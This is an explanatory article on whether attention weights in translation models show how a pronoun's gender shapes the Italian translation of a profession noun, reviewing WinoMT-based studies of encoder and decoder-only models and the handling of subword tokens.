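# Attention weights and the causal influence of source words in translation encoders

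## How a translation encoder represents a noun and its gender

Attention weights are numbers inside a neural translation model that set how much of one word's information goes into the model's representation of another word. It is disputed whether they show how a model arrived at its translation, but it is tempting to read them that way because researchers can print them for any sentence. A small grammatical problem in translating between English and Italian is a good case for examining this dispute.

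To translate "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" into Italian, a model must choose between "la bibliotecaria", a female librarian, and "il bibliotecario", a male one. Only the pronoun "she" indicates which is correct. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested this sentence and a version with "he" on three translation models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. All three produced the feminine form for "she" and the masculine form for "he", so the pronoun's gender affected how they translated the noun.

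### Gender in English and in Italian

English marks a person's gender mainly on pronouns and possessives, and on a few nouns such as "woman". Italian also marks it on articles, adjectives and verbs, through agreement (Mohammadi, 2025, *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*). Even nouns for inanimate things have a gender (Vanmassenhove, 2024, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*), so a translator into Italian has no neutral class of noun to use.

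In the Italian translation of the librarian sentence, only the article and the noun's ending show the librarian's gender. Italian usually drops the subject pronoun, so "because she knows" becomes "perché sa", and "sa" has the same form for a man and a woman. If a model outputs "il bibliotecario" where the English has "she", no later word in the Italian sentence shows that the librarian is a woman.

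The analyst's gender is a different case, because the English gives no clue to it. "L'analista" doesn't show which gender the model chose, since the article loses its vowel before "analista" and the noun has the same form for both genders. But OPUS-MT's translation begins "L'analista si è consultato", and the participle "consultato" is masculine, so the model translated the analyst as a man.

### From words to vectors

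All three models follow the Transformer design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). An encoder turns the whole source sentence into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder then produces the translation piece by piece, using those vectors and whatever it has already produced. Newer systems often drop the separate encoder. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes such "decoder-only" language models as the current state of the art in translation.

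A translation model reads text as subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its tokenizer splits any word outside that vocabulary into parts that are in it. The English-German model in "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) had a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. A short, common word like "she" is normally a single token, while "librarian" might be one token in one vocabulary and "librar" plus "ian" in another. The encoder computes a vector and a set of attention weights for each token, so a noun split into two tokens has two of each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below treats "librarian" as one token.

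Each token enters the encoder as a learned vector, 512 numbers long in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, plus a pattern of numbers that depends on its position in the sentence. At this stage the vector for "librarian" is identical in the "she" sentence and the "he" sentence. It may well lean towards the feminine if the training text had more female librarians than male ones, but it cannot yet reflect the pronoun. A stack of layers then revises the vector using information from other tokens, and each layer's output is the token's contextual representation. OPUS-MT has six encoder layers, while mBART and the version of NLLB-200 that Manna and colleagues tested have twelve.

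### One row of attention weights

Every layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "librarian" with the key of every token in the sentence, its own included, and the results decide how much of each token's value vector goes into the head's output for "librarian". For the whole sentence at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

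$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector (64 in the base model). For a single token $i$ the formula comes apart into an attention weight for each token $j$ and an output vector $o_i$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

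The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dot products also tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counters that. The softmax, the fraction on the left, turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1.

Suppose the source text were only "the librarian because she knows", followed by the marker that closes every input. With invented scores, the row for "librarian" in one head could look like this:

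| | the | librarian | because | she | knows | end marker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled score | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 | |
| Exponential of the score | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The attention weight from "librarian" to "she" is 0.50, and the weight from "librarian" to itself is 0.20. Suppose one coordinate of the value vectors carries gender, with +2 for "she", −2 for "he", +1 for "librarian" (a bias from training) and 0 for the other words. The head's output for "librarian" in that coordinate is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 = 1.2. If "he" replaces "she" and the weights stay the same, the output becomes 0.20 × 1 − 0.50 × 2 = −0.8. Real models have no coordinate that represents gender this neatly, and the weights would probably change too, because "he" has a different key. The effect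 of a source word still depends on the size and direction of its value vector as well as on its attention weight.

The row belongs to "librarian". The head computes another row for "she", in which the weight on "librarian" can be quite different from 0.50. Because each row sums to 1, the weight on the pronoun can fall simply because another token's score went up.

OPUS-MT has eight heads in each of its six encoder layers, so a sentence gives 48 weights from "librarian" to "she". The other two models have sixteen heads in each of twelve layers, so each gives 192.

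### What the rest of the layer adds

Once the heads have run, the layer joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the token's old vector through what is called the residual connection. Vaswani and colleagues write the new vector as $\text{LayerNorm}(x+\text{Sublayer}(x))$, where $x$ is the old vector, $\text{Sublayer}(x)$ is what attention computed, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. The old vector for "librarian" is therefore always part of the sum, whatever the heads compute. An attention weight of 0.50 is half of one head's weighting, which is far from half of the noun's new representation.

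A feed-forward layer comes next:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward network expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the base model), sets the negative numbers to zero and reduces the vector to its original length, again with a residual connection around it. It processes each position separately, so nothing from "she" can enter the vector for "librarian" at this step, but it can transform what attention has already brought in. In principle, it could turn "librarian" plus "female person" into something closer to what the decoder needs for "la bibliotecaria".

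The next layer repeats the procedure on the revised vectors, each of which now carries information from more than one word. In layer 1, the vector for "knows" may take in a lot of information from "she". If "librarian" then has a high weight on "knows" in layer 2, the pronoun's gender reaches the noun through "knows", even if no head in any layer has a high weight from "librarian" to "she".

### Three places for attention, and a confusing name

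The attention described so far is encoder self-attention, in which source tokens attend to source tokens. The decoder has two other kinds. In decoder self-attention, each token of the translation attends to itself and to the tokens before it. Cross-attention gives the decoder its access to the English sentence, using queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's output.

After the decoder of NLLB-200 has produced "L'analista ha consultato", it must choose between "la" and "il". Manna and colleagues (2026) note that the article is the first place where gender appears. The Italian so far contains no information about the librarian, so the gender has to come through cross-attention. It could come from the encoder's final vector at "librarian", if encoder self-attention has already put gender there. It could also come directly from the vector at "she", without involving the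 noun's vector, or from another position that has picked up the pronoun's gender.

In their 2025 study, Manna and colleagues focused on encoder self-attention, arguing that decoder self-attention covers only tokens already generated and so cannot account for a pronoun that follows its noun. The choice is reasonable, but it depends on the model using the first of these routes, and they cite earlier work suggesting that encoder-decoder models mix much of the context in the decoder.

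In their encoder study, Manna and colleagues write of attention from the "target word" to the gender cue. This can mislead a newcomer into thinking that an Italian word attends to an English pronoun, since "target" in translation ordinarily means the output language. The encoder contains no Italian words, and the study measured attention from the English noun, located by its position in the source sentence. In their 2026 study of decoder-only models, where the English sentence and its Italian translation form one long sequence, "target word" does mean the generated Italian noun, together with its article. The weights in the two studies are therefore different quantities. From here on, "profession noun" will mean the English noun, and "gender cue" the English pronoun.

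### The WinoMT test set

Both studies draw their sentences from WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer assembled in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). They combined two older collections built for coreference resolution rather than translation. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person.

The smaller collection is Winogender, from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). Its 720 sentences combine 60 occupations, two sentence templates for each occupation, two ways of naming a second person, and the pronouns "she", "he" and "they". Rudinger and colleagues asked ten online workers about each sentence, and 94.9% of the answers matched the intended reading, so people find these sentences easy.

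The rest comes from WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built using 40 occupations and presented in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*. Each WinoBias sentence, including the librarian sentence, has one pronoun and two people identified by occupation. In some sentences, the syntax identifies the referent. Others require knowledge of the world. In the librarian sentence, for example, a reader links "she" to the librarian because librarians tend to know about books. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, show that a small change in wording can change the referent. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, but if the ending is changed to "because he had good credentials", it probably refers to the secretary. A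 translation model that only copied the pronoun's gender onto the nearest profession noun would get many such sentences wrong.

WinoMT has 3,888 sentences, 720 from Winogender and 3,168 from WinoBias. Of these, 240 use "they", and the rest are split almost evenly between masculine and feminine pronouns. WinoMT also comes with two sets of 1,584 sentences each. In the pro-stereotypical set, the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation in United States labour statistics, and in the anti-stereotypical set it does not. Women made up 84% of librarians in the figures that Zhao and colleagues used, so "librarian ... she" is pro-stereotypical and "librarian ... he" is anti-stereotypical. The two form a minimal pair because they differ only in the pronoun. Minimal Pair Accuracy measures how often a model gets both members right.

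WinoMT has no reference translations, so a program determines the gender from the model's output, using a method from Stanovsky and colleagues. After the model translates every sentence, a word aligner called fast_align matches the English words to Italian ones, such as "librarian" to "bibliotecaria". spaCy, a language-processing library, then analyses the form of the Italian words, and the program compares the gender it finds with the gender of the English pronoun.

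The procedure makes mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers label 100 translations for each system and language, and the program agreed with them in 87% of cases on average, while the speakers agreed with each other in 90%. One known weak spot is the Italian article "l'", which is used for both genders. When the program finds no gender, it records "unknown", and, as Kocmi and colleagues explain, WinoMT counts these cases as errors. In the 2026 study, Manna and colleagues found that between 9.4% and 12.8% of cases were "unknown", depending on the model. In 2019 the four commercial systems that Stanovsky and colleagues tested on Italian scored between 38.9% and 42.4%, and mBART reached 60.9% in the 2025 study, but the remainder in each case includes both wrong genders and cases where the program found no gender.

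### Three questions about one pronoun

With the machinery in view, "did the model use the pronoun?" turns out to be three questions.

An attention weight, such as the 0.50 above, measures how much the profession noun attends to a given word. Every head in every layer has its own weight, and anyone with access to the model can print them.

Working out what the pronoun contributes to the noun's vector requires the attention weights, the value vectors, the residual connection and some account of the indirect paths through other tokens. Different ways of dividing up the vector may give different answers.

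Finding out how a pronoun affects a translation requires changing something and observing the output. The simplest change is to swap "she" for "he". If "la bibliotecaria" becomes "il bibliotecario" and nothing else in the input has changed, the pronoun caused the difference. The swap does not show how the gender information reached the output. It may have passed through the noun's vector, or the decoder may have taken it directly from the pronoun's position. In the second case, the encoder could have a high attention weight from "librarian" to "she" that has no effect on the choice between "la" and "il".

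## How attention from the noun to the pronoun has been measured

Manna and colleagues (2025) first tested how often three translation models match the noun's gender to the pronoun's. They then looked in the encoder for attention heads that might carry the pronoun's gender to the noun. The first test can show that the pronoun made a difference, because it compares translations of sentences that differ in one word. The second only measures attention weights, without changing the sentence or the model.

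The study used three open models that rank high among the translation models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The OPUS-MT model translates only from English into Italian and was trained on sentences paired with their translations. NLLB-200 handles 200 languages, and the study used a reduced version with 600 million parameters. mBART is also multilingual, but its developers first trained it to restore corrupted text in single languages. mBART dates from 2020 and NLLB-200 from 2022, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

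### Accuracy on WinoMT

Manna and colleagues scored each model on the full WinoMT set and on its pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets.

| Set | Model | All sentences | Masculine pronoun | Feminine pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% |
| Full | NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% |
| Full | mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% |
| Pro-stereotypical | OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 77.3% | 34.1% |
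| Pro-stereotypical | NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 87.4% | 62.5% |
| Pro-stereotypical | mBART | 76.6% | 92.2% | 61.0% |
| Anti-stereotypical | OPUS-MT | 34.2% | 59.1% | 9.2% |
| Anti-stereotypical | NLLB-200 | 47.3% | 70.4% | 24.2% |
| Anti-stereotypical | mBART | 54.0% | 71.9% | 35.9% |

All three models do better with masculine pronouns than with feminine ones, and better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The lowest figure is OPUS-MT's 9.2%, for feminine pronouns that go against the stereotype, such as "she" referring to a mechanic.

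These percentages don't show how often a model used the pronoun. A model that writes "il meccanico" for every mechanic gets the "he" sentence right and the "she" sentence wrong, so it scores 50% on the two together without using the pronoun. If most of the mechanics in a test set are men, it scores much higher.

### Minimal Pair Accuracy

To separate these cases, Manna and colleagues paired the sentences of the pro-stereotypical set with those of the anti-stereotypical set and computed:

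$$\text{MPA}=\frac{\text{minimal pairs with the right gender in both sentences}}{\text{all minimal pairs}}$$

A model that always writes "il meccanico" scores zero on MPA. OPUS-MT scored 6.12%, NLLB-200 30.24% and mBART 38.45%. The two stereotype sets have 1,584 sentences each. If every sentence has a partner, there are 1,584 pairs, and the three models passed about 97, 479 and 609 of them.

An accurate pair is good evidence that the pronoun affected the translation, since nothing else in the input changed. The percentage of accurate pairs is harder to interpret. A model that picked each gender at random would pass a quarter of the pairs. OPUS-MT passed far fewer because it tends to give a noun the same gender in both sentences. For professions classed as male in the labour statistics, for example, it was right in 77.3% of the "he" sentences and 9.2% of the "she" sentences. A pair can also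 fail when the translation is correct, because a form such as "l'analista" is the same for both genders.

Manna and colleagues also split the accurate pairs by stereotype. For OPUS-MT, 82.29% of the accurate pairs involved professions classed as female in the statistics, such as librarian, and 17.71% involved professions classed as male. The shares were 69.10% and 30.90% for NLLB-200, and 61.90% and 38.10% for mBART.

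These are shares of the successes, but success rates are clearer. The accuracy figures imply that half of the pairs involve female-stereotyped professions. On that basis, OPUS-MT passed about 10% of the pairs with a female-stereotyped profession and about 2% of those with a male-stereotyped one. The corresponding rates are 42% and 19% for NLLB-200, and 48% and 29% for mBART.

The asymmetry is real, but Manna and colleagues overstate it when they write that feminine cues "only trigger" the right gender for stereotypically feminine professions. mBART passed roughly 230 pairs with stereotypically male professions, translating the "she" sentence in each with a feminine noun. Their mechanic example does fit the claim, since none of the three models produced "la meccanica" for a mechanic who was "she".

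### From sentences to an attention map

For the second test, they kept only the accurate minimal pairs. They reasoned that if a model gives "librarian" the right gender in both sentences, the pronoun should strongly influence the vector for "librarian", and some heads might specialise in producing that influence.

The procedure first locates the two words. WinoMT records the position of the profession noun in each English sentence. The program finds the gender cue by searching the sentence for "he", "she", "him", "her" or "his". Some sentences contain two of these, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair". Manna and colleagues don't explain which one the program uses in these sentences, or whether it averages the two.

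The positions so far count words, but the encoder works on subword tokens. The program therefore matches successive tokens in the sentence to the noun and the pronoun until it has all the pieces of each. It then looks up the attention weight for those tokens in every head of every layer. If the noun has several pieces, the program takes the mean of their weights. Finally, it averages the results for each head over all the sentences in the accurate pairs.

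In symbols, let $N_s$ be the noun's tokens in sentence $s$ and $P_s$ the pronoun's tokens. The value for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ over a set of sentences $S$ is then

$$\bar a^{(\ell,h)}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\;\frac{1}{|N_s|\,|P_s|}\sum_{i\in N_s}\sum_{j\in P_s}a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}(s)$$

Suppose that "librarian" consists of "librar" and "ian", which attend to "she" with weights of 0.60 and 0.40 in one head. The sentence then contributes the mean of these weights, 0.50. If a second sentence contributes 0.10 in the same head, the average over the two sentences is 0.30, which sets the colour of one square in the map. The map has one square for each head in each layer.

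Manna and colleagues compared the value in each square with 1/13, or about 0.08, the weight each word would receive if a head spread its attention evenly over a sentence of average length. They treated heads with values well above that level as potentially relevant but did not set a cut-off.

### Which way the weight runs

Each token has its own row of attention weights, so a head's weight from "librarian" to "she" is separate from its weight from "she" to "librarian". A head with a high weight from "she" to "librarian" might help link the pronoun to the person it refers to, but it would not carry the pronoun's gender to the noun.

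Manna and colleagues describe their scores as attention from the profession noun to the pronoun, which is the direction in the formula above and the one their argument depends on. In the introduction they ask how far profession nouns attend to gender cues, and in the results they say the scores show "how much the target word attends to the gender cue". The captions of their encoder maps are less clear, because they refer to weights "between the gender cue (i.e., pronoun) and the profession noun", which fits either direction.

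Programs usually store a head's weights as a grid in which each row belongs to a token that attends and each column to a token that receives attention. To measure attention from the noun to the pronoun, the code should therefore put the noun's position first when it looks up a weight. If it put the pronoun's position first, the maps would look just as plausible but would show attention from the pronoun to the noun. The code has been released, so anyone who repeats the measurement can check the order.

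### The encoder and the cross-attention maps

Manna and colleagues looked at the encoder because its self-attention lets a noun attend to a later pronoun. But gender may also reach the Italian noun by other routes. In *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied translation from French into English. They found gender information in every token representation in the encoder and decoder, and concluded that it travels along several pathways.

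Manna and colleagues also measured the most direct alternative, cross-attention from the Italian noun to the English pronoun. They used fast_align to find the noun in each translation and averaged the cross-attention weights from it to the pronoun. They report in a footnote that the analysis "did not reveal notable patterns", and they put the full maps in an appendix.

If the decoder rarely attends to the pronoun when it produces the noun, the noun's own vector may already contain the gender, which would support the encoder route. But attention may also have been measured one step too late. In "la bibliotecaria", the article settles the gender before the noun begins, so the decoder can get the gender from "la" when it starts on "bibliotecaria". Manna and colleagues' 2025 paper describes no step that would include the article, but their next study did include it.

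### What the encoder maps showed

In OPUS-MT, one head in layer 2 of 6 stood out. In NLLB-200 and mBART, at least two heads stood out, which Manna and colleagues place in the middle to deep layers of NLLB-200 and the deeper layers of mBART. They show the averages as colours on a common scale and give no values for these heads in the text, so it's hard to tell how far the heads exceed 0.08.

In separate maps for masculine and feminine pronouns, attention to feminine pronouns was concentrated in fewer heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out, particularly in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, by contrast, some heads gave more weight to feminine pronouns and others to masculine ones.

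Manna and colleagues attribute this to the models treating the masculine as the default. A model that writes "il bibliotecario" by default can usually translate the masculine correctly without relying on the word "he", but it has to use "she" to produce the feminine. They cite earlier studies of language models that found a similar default. The explanation is plausible and fits the accuracy figures, but the maps cannot establish it, and Manna and colleagues give part of the reason.

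Each accurate pair includes one "she" sentence and one "he" sentence about the same profession, so the feminine and masculine maps cover the same nouns. In OPUS-MT, however, 82% of those nouns name female-stereotyped professions, so the pronoun fits the stereotype in most of the sentences behind the feminine map and contradicts it in most of those behind the masculine map. If a head gave more weight to pronouns that match the noun's stereotype, that alone would make the feminine map stronger. Only about 17 of OPUS-MT's accurate pairs involve male-stereotyped professions, which is too few to determine whether this happens. Manna and colleagues warn that the patterns may come from associations in the training data between certain professions and feminine pronouns.

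They also noticed that the two models with more distributed attention had the higher MPA, and suggested that gender disambiguation may benefit from a mechanism spread over several layers. This suggestion rests on a comparison of three models that also differ in depth, number of heads, training data and training method, any of which could account for the better translations. NLLB-200 and mBART have four times as many heads as OPUS-MT, so there are more heads in which a high average could occur.

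At one point, Manna and colleagues equate the attention weight with the cue's contribution to the noun's contextual representation, but that representation also depends on the value vectors and the residual connection. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that attention weights "should not be taken as definitive explanations" because the study establishes no causal relationship between the integration of the cue and the translation. To test for one, they recommend activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values with values from another run.

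This caution also applies to the two proposed remedies, fine-tuning the heads that seem to specialise in gender and forcing the model to give gender cues a minimum attention weight. Both would help only if the weight in those heads affects the translation.

In their 2025 encoder study, Manna and colleagues didn't control for the other person mentioned in the sentence. They didn't report the attention weight from "analyst" to "she" for the head in layer 2 of OPUS-MT. If that weight is as high as the weight from "librarian" to "she", the head attends to pronouns from any profession noun and isn't specific to the person whose gender is at issue. They added this check in their study of decoder-only models.

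### Moving the question to decoder-only models

Manna and colleagues presented the second study at a conference on language resources in Palma de Mallorca in May 2026. In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, in both the English sentence and the translation that follows it. "Librarian" comes before "she", so its vector cannot contain any information from the pronoun, however many layers the model has. The encoder measurement therefore has no counterpart in a decoder-only model. The Italian words come after "she" and can attend to it directly.

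Manna and colleagues chose three models with the same architecture, each with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads. Llama2 is a general-purpose language model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama2 after further pretraining on a mixture of single-language and parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, here for translation tasks. Because each model continues the training of the one before, any difference between two of them must come from the added training. This makes the comparison much cleaner than the one between OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, though Llama2 and the two Tower models are now old.

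Each model received a plain instruction to translate the text from English into Italian, with no sample translations. The prompt for TowerInstruct also included the formatting markers used in that model's tuning.

### Prior Bias

MPA counts how often a model fails to follow the pronoun. A model may fail because it makes little use of the pronoun, or because its default gender is too strong for the pronoun to override. To measure the default, Manna and colleagues rewrote WinoMT without gender cues. For example, they changed "because he needed to cut his hair" to "because they needed to cut their hair", and adjusted verbs and adjectives to fit. Prior Bias is the split between masculine and feminine forms in a model's translations of these neutral sentences, excluding those where the program detects no gender.

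| | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full set | 48.9% | 47.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy, masculine pronoun | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy, feminine pronoun | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| MPA | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Accurate pairs with a female-stereotyped profession | 73.4% | 77.4% | 50.4% |
| Prior Bias, masculine forms | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

Pretraining on translation data barely changed the results in this table, although TowerBase's developers had reported that it improved translation in general. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect, more than doubling accuracy on feminine pronouns while lowering accuracy on masculine ones by 5.5 points. The same arithmetic as before gives Llama2 success rates of about 19% on pairs with a female-stereotyped profession and 7% on pairs with a male-stereotyped one. TowerInstruct's rates are 37% and 36%.

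Part of the improvement in feminine accuracy could come from writing feminine forms more often. That can't explain all of it, because a model that wrote more feminine nouns regardless of the pronoun would not improve its MPA. Still, three quarters of TowerInstruct's gendered forms for the neutral sentences were masculine, and its MPA was slightly below that of mBART, a much smaller and older model.

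### Attention from the Italian noun

For every head, Manna and colleagues extracted the attention weight that the pronoun received when the model generated the Italian noun. They counted the article as part of the noun, so the weight for "la bibliotecaria" is an average over all its tokens. As before, they used only accurate minimal pairs. TowerBase had the fewest, 195, so they used that number for all three models. An initial analysis showed weaker attention to masculine pronouns than to feminine ones, and they analyzed only the feminine pronouns after that.

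It is not entirely clear which row of weights Manna and colleagues read. In the text they describe the weight at the step where the model generates the word, but in a caption they describe attention "from the translated profession noun". These can be different rows, because a language model chooses "la" from the vector at the token before it. The row for "la" exists only once "la" is part of the text, and the model uses it to choose the next token. If the program reads the rows of the Italian tokens themselves, its average omits the step at which the model chose between "la" and "il". The later rows could still matter for the noun's ending, though by then the article has already shown the gender.

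The weights were strongest in layers 8 to 20 and close to zero in earlier and later layers. Heads 10 and 25 in layer 15 stood out. Manna and colleagues also measured the weight on the same pronoun when the model translated the noun for the other person in the sentence, such as "nurse" in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", where "her" refers to the doctor.

| Weight on the pronoun in layer 15 | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
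|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10, from the noun the pronoun refers to | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Head 10, from the other noun | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Head 25, from the noun the pronoun refers to | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Head 25, from the other noun | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The weight from the other noun never exceeded 0.04, so the heads don't simply attend to a pronoun whenever the model writes the name of a profession. Position in the text can't fully explain the difference between the nouns, because the whole English sentence, including the pronoun, comes before both Italian nouns. The heads' queries and keys must already carry some information about which person the pronoun refers to, or about something correlated with it, such as word order. The control makes these two heads better candidates for a role in gender than anything in the encoder study, but it doesn't show whether the model would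 write a different article if their weights changed.

Manna and colleagues also checked whether TowerInstruct's extra formatting markers drew attention away from the sentence, which could have made the models hard to compare. They added up the attention that each model gave to its prompt tokens and found consistent totals, which they print as "∼0.77-0.78%". The percent sign looks like a slip, since weights in a row sum to 1 and a total of 0.77 would be 77%, but the comparison between models doesn't depend on the unit.

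### Attention rose before the translations improved

Attention to the pronoun and MPA did not rise together across the Tower models, although one would expect them to if that attention governed the choice of gender. Between Llama2 and TowerBase, the weight rose from 0.11 to 0.17 in head 10 and from 0.12 to 0.16 in head 25, while MPA fell from 13.1% to 12.3%. Between TowerBase and TowerInstruct, the weight rose by only 0.02 in head 10 and did not change in head 25, but MPA tripled to 36.7%.

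Manna and colleagues noticed the gap and suggest that pretraining on translation data teaches the model to find the pronoun and include it in the noun's representation, and that instruction tuning then teaches it to use that information. They cite earlier work in which later training mostly amplified signals that a model had already learned.

The Prior Bias figures suggest one way this could happen. Suppose a model adds up evidence for each gender, with its default worth 3 points for the masculine and "she" worth 2 points for the feminine. The model chooses the masculine. If more attention to the pronoun raises its value to 2.5, the model still chooses the masculine and MPA doesn't change. If further training then lowers the default to 2, the model chooses the feminine, although attention to the pronoun hasn't changed since the previous stage. With "he", it chooses the masculine throughout.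 These point values are invented, but the measured default did fall, from 85.6% masculine in TowerBase to 75.2% in TowerInstruct. On this account, the extra attention in TowerBase shifted the model's leaning, but too little to change many translations.

The figures would fit equally well if heads 10 and 25 had little to do with the article and instruction tuning had strengthened some other route from the pronoun to the translation. The two measures also cover different pairs. MPA covers all 1,584, whereas the attention averages cover only those the model got right, which leaves out about 88% of the test for TowerBase. Manna and colleagues matched the number of pairs across models but do not state that they used the same pairs, so some of the small differences between 0.16 and 0.19 could come from using different sentences.

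They acknowledge in their limitations section that the attention analysis is correlational, and they again call for causal methods. To choose between these accounts, someone would have to change the attention weights in heads 10 and 25 while TowerBase and TowerInstruct translate the same sentences, and see whether "la" becomes "il".

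## How subword segmentation changes the measurement

Each value in the attention maps of Manna and colleagues describes a pair of words, but an attention head computes weights only between tokens. If the tokenizer leaves both words whole, the pair has a single weight. If it splits a noun into three tokens and a pronoun into two, the head produces six weights for that pair, and the researcher has to choose how to reduce them to one number.

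### Adding over one word and averaging over the other

The usual rule comes from Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, a study of the attention heads in BERT, an English language model that has an encoder but no decoder. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in their data. To get the weight from word $W$ to word $U$, they added up the weights over the pieces of $U$, the word that receives attention, and took the mean over the pieces of $W$, the word that attends:

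$$A_{WU}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\;\sum_{j\in U}a_{ij}$$

The rule treats the two words differently because each token's row of weights sums to 1. The pieces of $U$ are columns in the same row, so their weights are shares of one total, and adding them gives the share of the whole word. The pieces of $W$ each have a row of their own. Adding three rows would give a total of 3, and averaging them brings the total back to 1:

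$$\sum_U A_{WU}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\sum_j a_{ij}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}1=1$$

Clark and colleagues needed this property because they compared words within a row. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of, for example, the verb that an object belongs to. If they had averaged over the pieces of the attended word, a verb in two pieces would have had half its total weight, and a word with fewer pieces could have been chosen instead. Their code on GitHub applies their rule when the user turns on an option for word-level attention.

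The argument from row totals determines how to treat the attended word, but it allows several ways to treat the attending word. The row of the noun's first piece also sums to 1, as does the row of its last piece or any weighted average of the rows. Taking the plain mean therefore also assumes that all the pieces matter equally.

### A split noun and a split pronoun

Suppose a noun is split into three pieces, which give "she" weights of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 in some head. The mean is 0.12, the same as for a noun whose three pieces each give "she" 0.12. An attention map of these means shows both nouns in the same colour, even though the last piece of the first noun accounts for 83% of its total weight on "she" (0.30 of 0.36) and the other two pieces hardly attend to the pronoun.

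Suppose the noun is one token and the gender cue is split into two pieces, which each receive an attention weight of 0.10. The other tokens share the remaining 0.80.

| Rule for the cue | Weight on the cue | Weight on everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over its pieces | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean over its pieces | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The cue receives a fifth of the head's attention, and the mean reports a tenth.

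In their encoder study, Manna and colleagues describe averaging attention weights over subword tokens without distinguishing the noun from the cue. They argue that "no further normalization is required" because the weights sum to 1 across all tokens. Averaging is right for the noun's pieces but wrong for a split cue, because it divides the cue's share of attention by the number of its pieces.

The mistake matters only if a tokenizer splits "he", "she", "him", "her" or "his". Manna and colleagues allow for the possibility but don't report how often it happens. It probably never does, because these are some of the most frequent words in English and tokenizers normally keep frequent words whole. Hugging Face's *NLLB* documentation shows the question "How was your day?" as seven tokens. Two are markers that the tokenizer adds, which leaves five for four words and a question mark, as one would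 expect if each word were a single token. Helsinki-NLP's *opus-mt-en-it* repository includes the whole vocabulary as a file, so checking OPUS-MT directly would take a few minutes.

The error would matter in a study that used rarer cues. A first name, "businesswoman" or a newer pronoun such as "xe" could easily be split into two or three pieces, and averaging would then make the model appear to attend less to the cues that were rarest in training.

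The tokenizer is more likely to split the profession nouns, since "hairdresser" and "housekeeper" are much rarer than "she". Splitting also varies by model. OPUS-MT's vocabulary covers two languages and NLLB-200's covers 200, so the same English noun may be a single token in one model and several in the other. The maps for the three models could therefore average over different numbers of rows even for the same sentences.

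### Which piece stands for the noun

Researchers who want a single attention weight for a noun split into subwords can use the mean weight of its pieces, the weight of one piece, or the highest weight. Each choice fits a different assumption about where the decoder gets the noun's gender when it produces the Italian translation.

| Choice | Score for 0.02, 0.04, 0.30 | Where the decoder would have to get the gender |
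|---|---|---|
| First piece | 0.02 | Mainly from the vector of the first piece |
| Last piece | 0.30 | Mainly from the vector of the last piece |
| Mean | 0.12 | From all the pieces equally |
| Maximum | 0.30 | From whichever piece attended most to the pronoun |

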